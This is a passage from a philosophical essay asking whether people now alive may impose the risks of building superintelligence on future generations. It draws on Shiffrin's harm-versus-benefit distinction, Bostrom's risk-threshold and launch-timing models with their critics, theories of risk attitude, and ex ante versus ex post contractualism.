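4. The guardian makes the decision for the patient's sake.

To see why each condition matters, suppose a healthy girl could have a transplant that carried a 15% risk of death and would improve her memory. Her parents should refuse, because she faces no serious harm without it. They should also refuse a transplant for sickle cell disease if a tablet worked just as well. If her father agreed to the transplant because a drug company had offered him money, his consent would lose much of its authority, even if the transplant was a good idea. The patient must also already exist, since nobody would think it worth creating a child with sickle cell disease in order to cure her. This condition is easy to overlook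 because hospital patients always meet it.

It can be hard to tell whether a guardian is acting for the patient's sake. Raho (2016) warns in *Critiquing the “Family-as-Unit” Myth in Pediatric Ethics* that parents may confuse a child's best interest with their own. HHS gives children who are wards of the state extra protection. If a study offers them no direct benefit and more than minimal risk, each ward must have an advocate with no ties to the research, the investigators or the organisation acting as guardian. A similar worry applies to people now alive, who would be deciding about AI for themselves as well as for later generations.

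These conditions apply to serious risks. Parents also drive healthy children to the beach, which carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash and doesn't save them from any harm. Perhaps the drive differs from the memory transplant only in the size of the risk. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks the kind of benefit matters too.

### Gold from the sky

Shiffrin's argument comes from a debate about "wrongful life" lawsuits. Suppose a boy has a painful condition that he could not have been born without, but his life is worth living. Can he claim damages from the people responsible for his birth? MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, a handout for a philosophy of law course, sets out the answer Shiffrin opposes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared the boy's parents or doctors to a rescuer who breaks a woman's arm while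 saving her from drowning. In his view, she has not really been harmed and cannot demand compensation, because the rescue outweighs the broken arm.

Shiffrin thinks the rescuer harms the woman but acts permissibly. On her account, which Singh summarises in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, harms are particular bad conditions, such as pain, disability and death. Benefits are particular good conditions, and a broken arm is still a harm even if it comes with a large benefit. Harms separate a person's life from her will, because she has to endure what is happening instead of directing it. Choosing the harm herself can remove some or all of that separation. This helps explain why a person may accept a bargain for herself that other people may not impose on her.

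The rescuer may break the woman's arm without asking because this prevents a greater harm. Shiffrin contrasts this with injuring someone to give him a pure benefit, an improvement that neither removes nor prevents a harm. Her examples include an extraordinary memory, twenty extra IQ points and the ability to drink heavily without side effects. We would think it wrong to break an unconscious man's arm to give him any of these, even if he ended up better off overall.

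Shiffrin illustrates this with a rich man who wants to share his money with the people of a nearby island, who don't need it but would be glad to have it. He has no other way to deliver it, so he flies over the island and drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. Most islanders are surprised and happy, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky may be better off with the gold and a broken arm than he was before, but she thinks that he, unlike the woman saved from drowning, can fairly demand compensation.

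Shiffrin thinks having a child is more like the gold drop than the rescue. A person who is never conceived is not in danger, so creating her cannot rescue her. Her parents give her many good things but also expose her to illness, grief and death, all without her consent. Shiffrin does not go so far as to say that procreation is always wrong, but she says parents must commit themselves to sharing or relieving the burdens their child will face, and she thinks this helps to justify legally required child support. Singh doubts that compensating someone later can make the original act permissible. Compensation could not justify the frontier AI gamble if the outcome were extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

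The gold drop is an imperfect test of Shiffrin's principle. As the MIT OpenCourseWare handout notes, Wealthy could have killed someone, and most people would not want to risk death for a gold brick. His act would be reckless even if the gold hit no one. The story may show only that it is wrong to gamble with people's lives to make them richer. This objection weakens Shiffrin's case against having children, but it does not help a defender of the frontier AI gamble, which also puts lives at risk.

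We might also explain the story by placing harms and benefits on a single scale, where a harm counts for more than a benefit of equal size and each further benefit adds less than the one before. Gold for people who are already comfortable would then be a poor exchange for a broken arm. A big enough benefit could still justify the injury on this account, whereas Shiffrin ordinarily rules out such exchanges unless the person agrees. A defender of the gamble who expects enormous benefits from AI therefore has good reason to prefer the single scale.

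The handout ends with a more general objection. If Shiffrin is right, almost everyone could claim damages from their parents, and we may be more confident that this is false than that her premises are true.

### Would the child have agreed?

A simpler explanation of the difference between the rescuer and Wealthy is that the drowning woman would have agreed to a broken arm, but Unlucky might not have agreed to the gold drop. If so, parents can defend themselves by saying that their child would have agreed to be born.

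Shiffrin replies that what we may presume about someone's consent already depends on whether we are preventing a harm. When we don't know a person's wishes, we presume that she would accept a lesser harm to avoid a greater one, but that she would not accept a harm merely to gain a benefit. This is reasonable because people differ a great deal over which benefits are worth suffering for, while nearly everyone wants to avoid a harm like drowning. Shiffrin also asks whether Wealthy would have to show that Unlucky would certainly consent, that Unlucky would probably consent, or that a rational person would have to consent.

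Singh finds the presumption in favour of consent especially weak for someone who does not exist. No child suffers if her parents decide not to conceive her, and they cannot judge from her character whether she would consent, because she does not have one yet. Singh adds that the harms of life are serious and long-lasting, and that the only way to escape them all is to die.

Singh then considers whether paternalism could support the parents' reply. Governments tax cigarettes and make children go to school, and one defence of such policies is that everyone ought to agree to health and education, whatever they want. If this justifies harming people for their own benefit, perhaps it can also justify creating them. But Singh argues that the convincing examples all involve preventing harm. Smoking makes people ill, and a poor education can do immense damage, especially to someone born into poverty.

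Singh then invents a case in which the benefit is pure. Tourists are asleep on a train during a magnificent sunset over a rainforest. Their guide does not have time to wake them one by one, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat and bunk, and they wake in time to see the last of the sunset. It would be ungrateful to complain about the shock. But if the current might burn or scar some of them, Singh doubts that the guide could presume that they would all agree. He concludes that we may sometimes cause trivial harms for a pure benefit, but that no human life contains only trivial harms.

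The philosopher Rivka Weinberg thinks paternalism is justified in procreation because children do not have a right to consent. Singh answers that a serious harm needs an adequate justification whether or not its victim has that right. David DeGrazia says that parents usually expose children to harm, along with the chance of great benefits, rather than imposing harm on them. Singh thinks this distinction deserves more discussion but that the lack of hypothetical consent is a problem either way. AI developers could also say that they are only exposing people to harm, but Wealthy, who did not intend to hit anybody, could say the same.

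Singh's answer about schooling creates a problem for his own side. If going without an education is a harm, going without other important goods might be one too, and far fewer benefits would count as pure. A defender of the frontier AI gamble could then say that going without a cure for dementia is at least as harmful as going without school.

### Whether AI would be a rescue or a gift

The case for calling it a rescue starts from Shiffrin's own account of harm, which counts pain, disability and death as harms even when they are a normal part of life. Unless someone finds better treatments, many people born in the next century will develop cancer and dementia, and nearly all of them will grow old and frail. Prevention can help people who are not ill yet. Many countries require millers to add folic acid to flour because it helps to prevent spina bifida, including in children whose parents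 have not met yet. If that protects those children, research into dementia today can protect people who will be old in 2230. Bostrom's heart patient could be said to have a hereditary disease that his descendants will also have unless someone cures it.

However, much of what people hope for from superintelligence goes well beyond curing disease. Great wealth and sharper minds look very much like the items on Shiffrin's list of pure benefits. Like the islanders before the gold fell, people in 2150 may be comfortable without superintelligence, after another century of ordinary medical progress. A rescue also requires someone who would otherwise have been in danger. If developing AI changes who is born, many of the people who enjoy its cures would never have existed without it, so it would not have saved them from growing old.

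Very long lives are harder to classify. Since death is a harm on Shiffrin's account, postponing it from 85 to 300 seems to count as preventing a harm. Suppose surgeons offer an operation for healthy newborns that kills 15% of them and lets the rest live in good health to 300. It raises a baby's life expectancy from 85 years to 255 (0.85 × 300), and no safer method exists. Many parents would surely refuse, given that 31 of the 67 parents in the sickle cell interviews would accept no risk of death even for a cure. If they would be right to refuse, then either the extra centuries are more like a pure benefit than like preventing a harm, or expected years of life are a poor measure of a child's interest. A defender of the gamble could reply that the parents would be making a mistake, but would then be using a standard that many real guardians reject.

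The benefits of AI are probably of different kinds, and a guardian should judge them separately. Curing diseases in people who would exist anyway plausibly counts as a rescue, while making comfortable people richer does not. Someone who accepts Shiffrin's distinction cannot simply add the two benefits together and weigh the total against the risk of catastrophe. The FDA's advice to judge each procedure separately also suggests that if less dangerous AI systems could find the same cures, the cures would not justify building the more dangerous ones.

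Even if the gamble on AI is a rescue, it differs from breaking someone's arm while pulling them out of the water, because the harm it risks could be greater than the harm it might prevent. An attempt to spare people dementia in their eighties could kill them in their twenties, so the gamble could be in their interest only if catastrophe were unlikely enough. Parents who agree to a bone marrow transplant face the same kind of choice, since the transplant may kill a child who could have lived for decades with her disease.

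## How much risk would be in a person's interest

A bone marrow transplant is in a child's interest only if the chance that it kills her is low enough, and the same holds for the frontier AI gamble. How low depends on what a person stands to lose and gain. Bostrom calculates that, on his simplest assumptions, launching superintelligence would lengthen the life expectancy of the average person now alive even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. The result is different for someone born a century later, mainly because she loses much less by waiting.

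### The threshold for people now alive

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Roughly 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who faced that same risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

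Let r be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40.

The chance of survival, 1 − r, has to be greater than 40/1,400, which is 2.9%, so r has to be below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the chance of survival would have to be greater than 40/60, so r would have to be below 33%.

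The general formula also covers the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. A constant yearly death rate of m gives an average of 1/m more years, so a rate of 2.5% gives 40. Let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better for the average person if

r < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the 33% threshold doubles to 67%. The 97% threshold is already close to 100%, so it rises only to 98.6%.

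In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. Two other assumptions matter much more than the exact number, which has little effect once it is large. Raising it to a million years would only move the threshold from 97.1% to 99.996%.

One assumption is that everybody gets the longer life. A commenter in the same discussion asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and a risk of one in 70,000 would make the launch a bad bet for the average person.

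The calculation also assumes that the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero. Another commenter thinks that a near miss, such as an AI that serves a few powerful people, could leave large numbers of people in servitude they can't escape. Suppose failure would be as bad for a person as 1,400 good years would be good. The condition becomes (1 − r) × 1,400 − r × 1,400 > 40, so the threshold falls from 97% to 49%.

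### What delay, discounting and risk aversion change

Never launching and launching today are not the only choices. If safety research makes the system less dangerous each year, a person may do better to wait, though she may also die while waiting. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage. The best moment to launch comes when that risk has dropped to

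(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s),

where s is the rate at which the risk is falling. If it falls by 10% a year, this works out at about 19%. So if the risk is 20% today, people should wait eight months.

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because a short wait is enough. Moderate progress or an extremely high initial risk favours the longest delays.

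Bostrom then adds complications. The table gives the best delay in three situations as he adds them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
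| The same again, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting future years greatly lowers the risk that would be in a person's interest. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year values an expected 1,400 years at about 33 of today's years, and an expected 40 years at about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much to her as the shorter one, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest risk at which launching now is better for her than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure applies only if she cares as much about her thousandth year as about next year.

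A higher discount rate can instead shorten the best delay if life after the launch would be far better, because an impatient person wants that better life soon.

The model treats risk aversion as diminishing returns to extra years of life, so ten more years are worth more to someone who expects 30 than to someone who expects 1,390. Bostrom's main figure, taken from studies of how people value length of life, implies that doubling a person's remaining years makes them about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with 40 years left would therefore refuse a coin flip between death and 80 years, and would accept only if winning gave her at least 102. This fairly mild risk aversion lengthens the delays in the table by less than five years.

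In a more detailed version of the model, researchers learn fastest just after they have built a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to launch if they go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to set a launch date in advance.

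### Objections to the model

In a footnote, Bostrom says that r could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One commenter noticed that the simple model then permits killing 97% of people today to give the other 3% another 1,400 years, just as it permits a 97% risk to everyone. Either way, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 (0.03 × 1,400).

Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would go up, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits and losses are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to treat a lottery in which someone kills people differently from a decision to let technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, and the lottery would produce very unequal ones.

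The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model recommends launching when it reaches 32%. The commenter also thinks the gamble with everyone's life is worse than the option in which 3% survive, at least for anyone who cares about later generations, because the survivors could have children.

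The commenter is right that adding up expected years cannot distinguish the two cases. There may well be other reasons to distinguish them, as Bostrom suggests, but a defender of the gamble has to supply them separately. The contrast between killing people and letting technology advance is also less clear than it sounds, since a company that launches a dangerous system does more than let technology advance.

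The mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model counts only people alive today and largely leaves out what they actually want. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the suggestion crazy. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about their own interests, and he rejects such paternalism when it means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

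He is also angry that the paper does not discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. His proposal would do a good deal to protect people now alive, but it would not give a vote to anyone born later.

Jan Kulveit made a similar criticism, that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and hands the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision about AI, whoever ought to make it. He also said that he would not defend concern only for existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it gives little help to anyone using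 the paper's figures to justify imposing the risk, because it leaves open who may accept the risk and what else they must consider.

Another critic imagines earlier generations reasoning the same way. They too were going to die, and could have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of living for centuries. If they had done so whenever the calculation favoured it, humanity might well have died out long ago. We are the future people those gambles would have put at risk, and few of us would think our ancestors were entitled to take them.

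The recommended dates also depend heavily on the assumption that people are completely indifferent to later generations. One commenter rebuilt the timing model to see what people would choose if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With an initial 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay reduces life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 6%.

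### Someone born long after the launch

In the same discussion, Bostrom said that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, their interests would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. Someone not yet born is already individually safe during a delay.

Suppose a woman will be born in 2150 whatever anyone does about AI. In reality, the decision whether to delay AI would affect who is born, but ignoring this makes it easier to see what she would lose from delay. The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate.

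If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, her risk threshold is almost as high as everyone else's. She can expect to live about 73 years without superintelligence, if medicine doesn't improve, and 1,400 with it, so launching is better for her if the risk is below about 95%. Her interests differ from ours mainly on when to launch.

A delay before 2150 harms her only if something else destroys civilisation in the meantime, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Call the yearly chance of this the background risk, h. Suppose the risk from AI, r, starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. She will have a good life if civilisation lasts until the launch and the launch succeeds.

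Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by 0.05r. It also exposes the world to another year of background risk, which would waste a launch that had a 1 − r chance of success, so the cost is h × (1 − r). She gains from waiting as long as the first number is bigger. The best moment comes when they are equal:

0.05r / (1 − r) = h.

If background risk is 0.1% a year, r must first fall to about 2%, which takes about 46 years. At 1% a year, r only has to fall to 16.7%, which takes under four years.

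The same rule gives a close approximation for people now alive if we replace background risk with their 2.5% yearly chance of dying. The best time to launch for them is as soon as r is below 33%. Since r starts at 20%, they do best if the launch happens immediately.

| Yearly cost of waiting | AI risk at the best moment | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome if launched then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 46 years | 94% |
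| 0.5% | 9.1% | 16 years | 84% |
| 1% | 16.7% | Under 4 years | 80.4% |
| 2.5% (people now alive) | 20% | None | 80% |

An immediate launch would give the woman an 80% chance of a good life. With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 46 years raises this to 94%, so she benefits greatly from the delay. With a background risk of 1%, the best delay raises it by only about 0.4 percentage points, so she has little reason to care whether the launch is delayed.

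A 46-year delay would be very bad for people now alive. More than two thirds of them would die before the launch, and their average life expectancy would be about 460 years instead of 1,120. A launch date can therefore be very good for them and bad for a future person, even if everyone agrees about the facts. This conflict of interest makes it harder to treat them as her guardians.

Bostrom mentions an earlier model by Binder (2021) that leads to the same rule. It balances the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. Binder's model concerns humanity's survival, not any particular person's interest. In this model, if safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1%.

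The agreement arises because someone who will be born in the distant future gets nothing unless civilisation survives. But governments and companies face dangers of their own. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch at a risk of about 9%. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. The government launches immediately, although humanity would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. The technique still helps on balance, because without it the government would have waited only a little longer and launched at a risk above 8%. Safety research would backfire if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was much lower.

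### Why delay might cost future people more

The 46-year figure assumes that delay only gives researchers more time. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and several of them would matter more to the woman of 2150 than to anyone alive today.

Background risk may not stay at 0.1%. AI systems short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, and a pause would prolong the period in which the world has those systems but no better ones to defend itself with. Such a disaster would count against delay only if it still affected people in 2150. A war that killed a billion people in 2040 would be a catastrophe for people alive then, but the woman might be born into a world that had recovered.

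The AI risk may not keep falling either. Development could move to secret military projects or to countries that take fewer precautions. If computer chips and algorithms continued to improve during the pause, AI might advance very rapidly when it ended, and people would have had no practice living with weaker systems. The r in the equation would then fall by less than 5% a year, or even rise.

A pause could itself do lasting damage. Enforcing it might require powerful surveillance and control, which could make governments more totalitarian. A temporary ban might also become permanent, so that superintelligence never arrived. People now alive would suffer under a bad government for a few decades, but the woman might live under it her whole life. If each year of delay carries a 0.3% chance of some permanent outcome as bad for her as the end of civilisation, adding this to the background risk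 of 0.1% cuts her best delay from 46 years to about 20.

One commenter objects that most of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is true, but people can only try to bring about a successful pause, so the calculation should include the chance of failure, just as it should include the chance of a failed launch.

### Choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown

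In most of these calculations, a 50% chance of 80 years of life counts the same as 40 years for certain. Many people would disagree with that, and we cannot ask the woman of 2150 whether she would.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory for people who care about risk itself, and not only about how much each extra year is worth. It values a gamble with two outcomes by taking the value of the worse one and adding the improvement that the better one would bring, multiplied by a weight that depends on the better one's probability (Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). In the standard theory, the weight is the probability itself, but a cautious person uses a smaller weight. If she squares the probability, for example, an 80% chance of success gets a weight of 0.64.

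In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak thinks that when our decisions mainly affect future people, we should give more weight to the worse possible consequences, while still giving some weight to the better ones. Mogensen explains that she bases this on a rule about choosing for another person. If we know the person's attitude to risk, we should use it. If we don't, we should assume they are as cautious as anyone can reasonably be, so that they cannot reasonably object that we took too big a risk with their life.

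Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Someone this cautious would give an even chance of success a weight of one sixth. We can apply this to the thresholds for people now alive by using a simple curve that passes through that point (the probability raised to the power of about 2.6). Even someone this cautious could then accept a 75% risk for a benefit of 1,400 years, down from 97%, but only a 15% risk for a modest benefit, down from 33%.

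The woman's attitude to risk does not affect the best launch date in the illustration. She either has a good life or loses everything, so however cautious or bold she is, she will want the highest chance of the good life, which launching after 46 years gives her. Her attitude matters when a third outcome is possible, either one in between, such as an ordinary life under a permanent ban, or one worse than never having lived.

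If some outcomes are worse than extinction, caution can favor extinction over survival. Suppose humanity's future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The future is worth 40 on average, but with the same cautious curve it is worth about −20, so extinction looks better. Richard Pettigrew makes an argument of this kind in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory that leads to this result, but he does not say which conclusion we should draw. Advising caution therefore doesn't settle what to do about the frontier AI gamble, because a person who most fears extinction may want a different policy from someone who most fears a lasting catastrophe.

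Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk doesn't commit us to being cautious about the future as a whole. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two people gets ten extra years of life. The total is certain to be ten years, but each person has an even chance of getting nothing. If we want to respect their attitudes to risk, he thinks, we should evaluate the gamble each person faces and only then combine the results. This method needs a level of welfare for each person in every outcome, but someone who will exist in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others. He concludes that respect for people's attitudes to risk may be irrelevant to choices about the distant future.

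Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also argue that a version of the non-identity problem weakens the case for considering the attitudes of future people. If they are right, a guardian might use expected welfare alone, though that leaves out the reluctance some parents may feel to risk a child's life, whatever the odds.

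People can also reasonably disagree about the odds. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, describes a gamble that affects two people and depends on whether the stock market rises. If the two can rationally hold different beliefs about the market, we have to decide whose probabilities to use before we can say whether the gamble is good for them, even if they have the same attitude to risk. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, someone who thinks the AI risk starts at 5% would have the woman of 2150 wait 19 years for a launch, while someone who thinks it starts at 90% would have her wait 75 years.

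## Whether a favourable prospect for each person is enough

Suppose people could settle these disagreements, and the frontier AI gamble gave every future person a better prospect than she would have without it. A defender of the gamble could then tell each of them that going ahead was in her ex ante interest, although some might still end up with terrible lives.

Surgery was in the ex ante interest of the girl with the heart defect, despite a 10% chance that it would kill her. If a thousand families in the same position choose surgery, about a hundred girls will die, and it is hard to say that any of the parents did wrong. But someone who imposes that risk on all thousand girls at once knows that some will die under a policy that benefits the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes a moral difference.

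### How contractualists compare complaints

Much of the disagreement is among contractualists such as Scanlon, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit an act. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for personal reasons, or complaints, such as that the principle would leave them injured. A person can't complain on behalf of a group, or because total welfare would be lower. Contractualists consider the reasons that anyone in her position would have, so they don't need to know her name or tastes.

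Contractualists compare complaints one at a time. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells an example of Scanlon's in which a worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks after an accident in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. The viewers' combined annoyance might outweigh his pain, but contractualists compare his complaint with each viewer's separately, and his is far stronger. They think it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

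Anyone who defends the AI gamble by pointing to each person's prospects offers the kind of justification contractualists ask for. But someone who argues this way can't also appeal to the trillions of people who might benefit, because contractualists do not add up benefits to different people.

### A vaccine that will kill a thousand children

The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million young children if nobody acts. The authorities can produce only one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. The children's outcomes are independent, so about a thousand will almost certainly die.

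Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, assigns numbers to the outcomes. If a life in full health is worth 10 and death is worth 0, a life with a paralysed leg might be worth 8. Each child's expected welfare is then 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one (0.999 × 10).

Ex ante contractualists, including Frick and Aaron James, compare people's prospects, so they discount a harm by its probability. No child has a better prospect with the safe vaccine, so on their view no child can complain about the risky one. Frick argues that if we cared about only one child, we would choose the risky vaccine for her, and that adding more children in the same position, even a million, gives us no reason to change our minds. James makes a similar point about ambulances. Most of us accept that they may break normal traffic rules, although they will occasionally kill someone, because each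 of us may need to reach a hospital quickly.

Ex post contractualists, who once included Scanlon, compare the losses people will actually suffer. They can do this in advance, because they already know that someone will die if the children receive the risky vaccine. A child who dies after receiving it loses a life worth 8 that she would have had with the safe vaccine, while nobody who receives the safe vaccine loses more than 2. Ex post contractualists should therefore choose the safe vaccine, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg.

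Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The same reasoning seems to rule out air travel and large building projects, which foreseeably kill a few people and bring only moderate benefits to each of the others. Steuwer also shows that the answer can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose every Californian will lose a finger because of polluted groundwater unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident a one in 40 million risk of death. If the state adds it, there is a 63% chance that at least one of its 40 million people will die. If Santa Barbara County adds it for its 450,000 residents, the chance is about 1%. An ex post contractualist might have to forbid the state from adding the chemical while permitting every small county to add it, even though each resident faces the same risk either way.

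In a variant of Frick's example, a selective vaccine completely protects 999,000 children but does nothing for the other thousand because of their genes, and the doctors know which children these are. Average welfare is again 9.99, and a thousand children die, the same number we would expect to die with the risky vaccine. But each of those thousand children has a prospect worth 0. Each can complain that she is certain to lose the life worth 8 that the safe vaccine would give her, so both kinds of contractualist would choose the safe vaccine over the selective one.

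A gamble can therefore be a good bet for the average person without being a good bet for everyone. If anyone could tell beforehand that some group would bear the dangers of AI and benefit little from it, that group would have the same complaint as the thousand children.

### When ignorance hides the victim

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau describes a hundred labourers who are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could find and remove it, but you are weak and would catch pneumonia. If you leave it there, it will injure exactly one labourer, and the injury will be ten times as bad as your pneumonia. On the ex ante version, each labourer must discount the injury by 99%, which leaves a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong, because you know that somebody will suffer the injury, and not knowing who is no reason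 to care less.

Rüger raises the same objection to Frick. Suppose the doctors test the children for the genetic trait, find exactly a thousand who have it, and then lose the records. As far as anyone knows, each child's prospect with the selective vaccine has risen to 9.99, so Frick must now allow that vaccine, although nothing about the children has changed.

In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box and kill the person inside, or shoot at the other 25 and leave those hostages disfigured, each with a welfare of 9.5. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, a contractualist should save her. If the glass is opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist would then let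 him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see who is in the weak box should change what we ought to do.

Steuwer tries to meet this objection while keeping what is attractive in the ex ante version. He uses a series of cases by Michael Otsuka and adds the last one himself. To stop a pathogen that would kill millions, the authorities must accept one of two side effects. Either Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, will lose his leg, or each of 40 million Californians will be exposed to a one in 40 million risk of death.

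| Case | What happens in California | Chance that anyone dies | Deaths if anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dust kills the one resident with a certain genetic trait | 100% | One |
| Wheel | A random wheel selects one resident to die | 100% | One |
| Guns | A separate random gun points at each resident | 63% | Usually one or two |
| Gas | A gas may turn toxic and kill everyone | 1 in 40 million | 40 million |

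In every case, the expected number of deaths is one. In Dust, nobody knows who has the trait, but one particular person is already certain to die if the authorities choose California. Steuwer gives her the full complaint against certain death, which outweighs Bob's complaint about his leg. In Wheel, no Californian faces more than a tiny risk before the wheel spins, so Steuwer would allow the authorities to choose California. Otsuka would choose Florida in both cases.

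Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless. The authorities can truthfully tell a luckless victim that she had an excellent chance of escaping, but a doomed victim never had any chance. On his view, whether a mass vaccination with rare fatal side effects is acceptable may depend on whether the side effects come from random mutations or from genes that some people already carry.

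A guardian who knows that one of the many children in his care carries a gene that makes a vaccine fatal should therefore object to the vaccine on her behalf, even if he doesn't know which child she is. She would agree to it only because she didn't know about her gene, and Steuwer thinks hypothetical consent based on such ignorance carries little moral weight.

Rüger doubts that anything in the physical world is truly random. If nothing is, every victim might seem doomed. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe events. Even if physics determines how a coin will land, the result is open for people deciding whether to toss it, because nobody can choose the exact force of the toss.

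This is a good answer for coins, but whether a particular AI system would turn against people may depend on how its developers have already built it, much as the vaccine's effect depends on a child's genes. If that system would kill everyone, though, no hidden victim would be harmed for the benefit of the others. Steuwer's worry about doomed victims is more relevant to an AI system that would harm only some people.

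### What the winners owe the losers

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) raises a different objection to the ex ante version. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses his arm when debris from a passing aircraft hits him. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel, and each of them has a one in a million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. An airline could pay that sum to each injured person, or it could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more.

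Before any accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person. If the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who cared only about the average result would prefer to be paid in advance. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to insist that Jeb get more than his dollar, and Endörfer thinks it would be callous to offer him nothing else. People who dislike risk would want a larger advance payment, but he thinks some amount would usually satisfy them too.

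A defender might say that everyone has a general duty to help people like Jeb. Endörfer replies that if the duty requires only emergency care, the result is still callous. If it requires help worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel as well, so the ex ante version loses one of its main advantages. A defender might also say that Jeb could have spent his 50 cents on insurance. That might make the advance payment less callous for Jeb, but people born after the launch of an AI system can't buy insurance beforehand.

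Endörfer prefers the ex post version, on which air travel is acceptable if the victims receive enough compensation afterwards. Nobody can compensate a person for her own death, so for fatal risks he compares numbers. He allows ambulances to speed if doing so saves more lives than it takes. He is willing to ban a practice that will kill someone if the ban would deprive other people of only minor benefits.

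### A compromise

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have lived under. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith without Smith's consent. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in danger. If it does fire, Smith has that complaint and another about his death.

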